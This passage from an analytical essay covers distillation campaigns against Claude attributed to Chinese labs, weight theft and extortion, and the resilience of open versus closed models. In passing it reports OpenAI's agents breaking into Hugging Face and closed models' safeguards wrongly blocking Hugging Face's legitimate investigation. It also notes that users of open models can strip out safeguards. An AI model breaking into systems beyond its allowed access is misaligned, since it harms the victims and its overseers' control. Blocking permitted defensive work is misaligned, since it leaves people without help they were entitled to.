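Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes unauthorised campaigns against its Claude models by seven China-based laboratories since February. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that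 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns against Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. China has rejected the American claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it is the only party with complete records of the traffic.

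An egress limit does little against distillation, because the answers are the product the company sells. If the answers in Alibaba's campaign averaged 500 words, the 151 million exchanges carried about 450 gigabytes, twice the size of the compressed file in the earlier example. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $2.5 million. Even ten times that would be far less than the training cost of a leading model. The owner has to look for suspicious customers instead of unusual volumes of data, and Tom's Hardware notes that laboratories can also buy records of other people's conversations, which leaves the owner no customer to ban.

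Distillation produces a less exact copy, and Brown and colleagues point out that distilled models typically do much worse than the ones they imitate. Anthropic replies that its own research found large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Both can be true, since a weak model can improve a lot and still fall short of the model it imitates. The small gap between open and closed models is consistent with Anthropic's account, but also with Chinese laboratories doing good research of their own, and nobody has published a reliable way to tell the two explanations apart.

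In the swing formula, δ for distillation can start slightly below zero, because an honest buyer pays for the answers. If the buyer uses stolen payment cards, the owner bears the cost of the computing. λ requires more than for stolen weights, because the captor needs chips to train a model as well as to run it. The owner's legal protection is also weak. RedMonk notes that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, and that developers complain that distillation is a breach of contract.

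### The file and the service

Nobody can block a file's route to market the way the ELN blocked a pipeline. To deprive the owner of its model, an attacker would have to destroy every copy. If each of the 20 copies in the earlier example had an independent 50 percent chance of surviving an attack, all of them would be lost about once in a million attempts. When weights are open, even the developer can't find all the copies.

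The service that runs the model is much easier to interrupt. It needs clusters, electricity and network connections, and the Gulf strikes put some of Amazon's data centers out of service for months. The provider can also refuse a customer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used an open model, which @IT identifies as GLM, and no provider could block the model's use.

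The same independence also helps people with worse purposes. A closed provider can ban an account, and its users can't remove the model's safeguards by editing the weights. With an open model, a user can do that without the developer ever knowing. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need open models for the same reason Hugging Face needed them, and asked governments not to prohibit them. The White House had suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. Such a ban could stop an open model from earning money in the United States, but it wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

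A thief who steals a closed model's weights can attempt a different kind of holdup by threatening to publish them. In the example above, publication would cost the owner $2.5 billion or more, so the owner might pay a large sum to prevent it. But the thief's promise not to publish is even less credible than a guerrilla group's promise to stop bombing, because the thief can't prove that no copy remains. An owner who pays once could face the same demand a month later, though the threat weakens as open models catch up.

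Some users of open-weight models still depend on suppliers. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, and @IT describes Kimi K3 as too large to run locally in practice. Most of its users rent access from a company with a cluster, and that company can cut them off.
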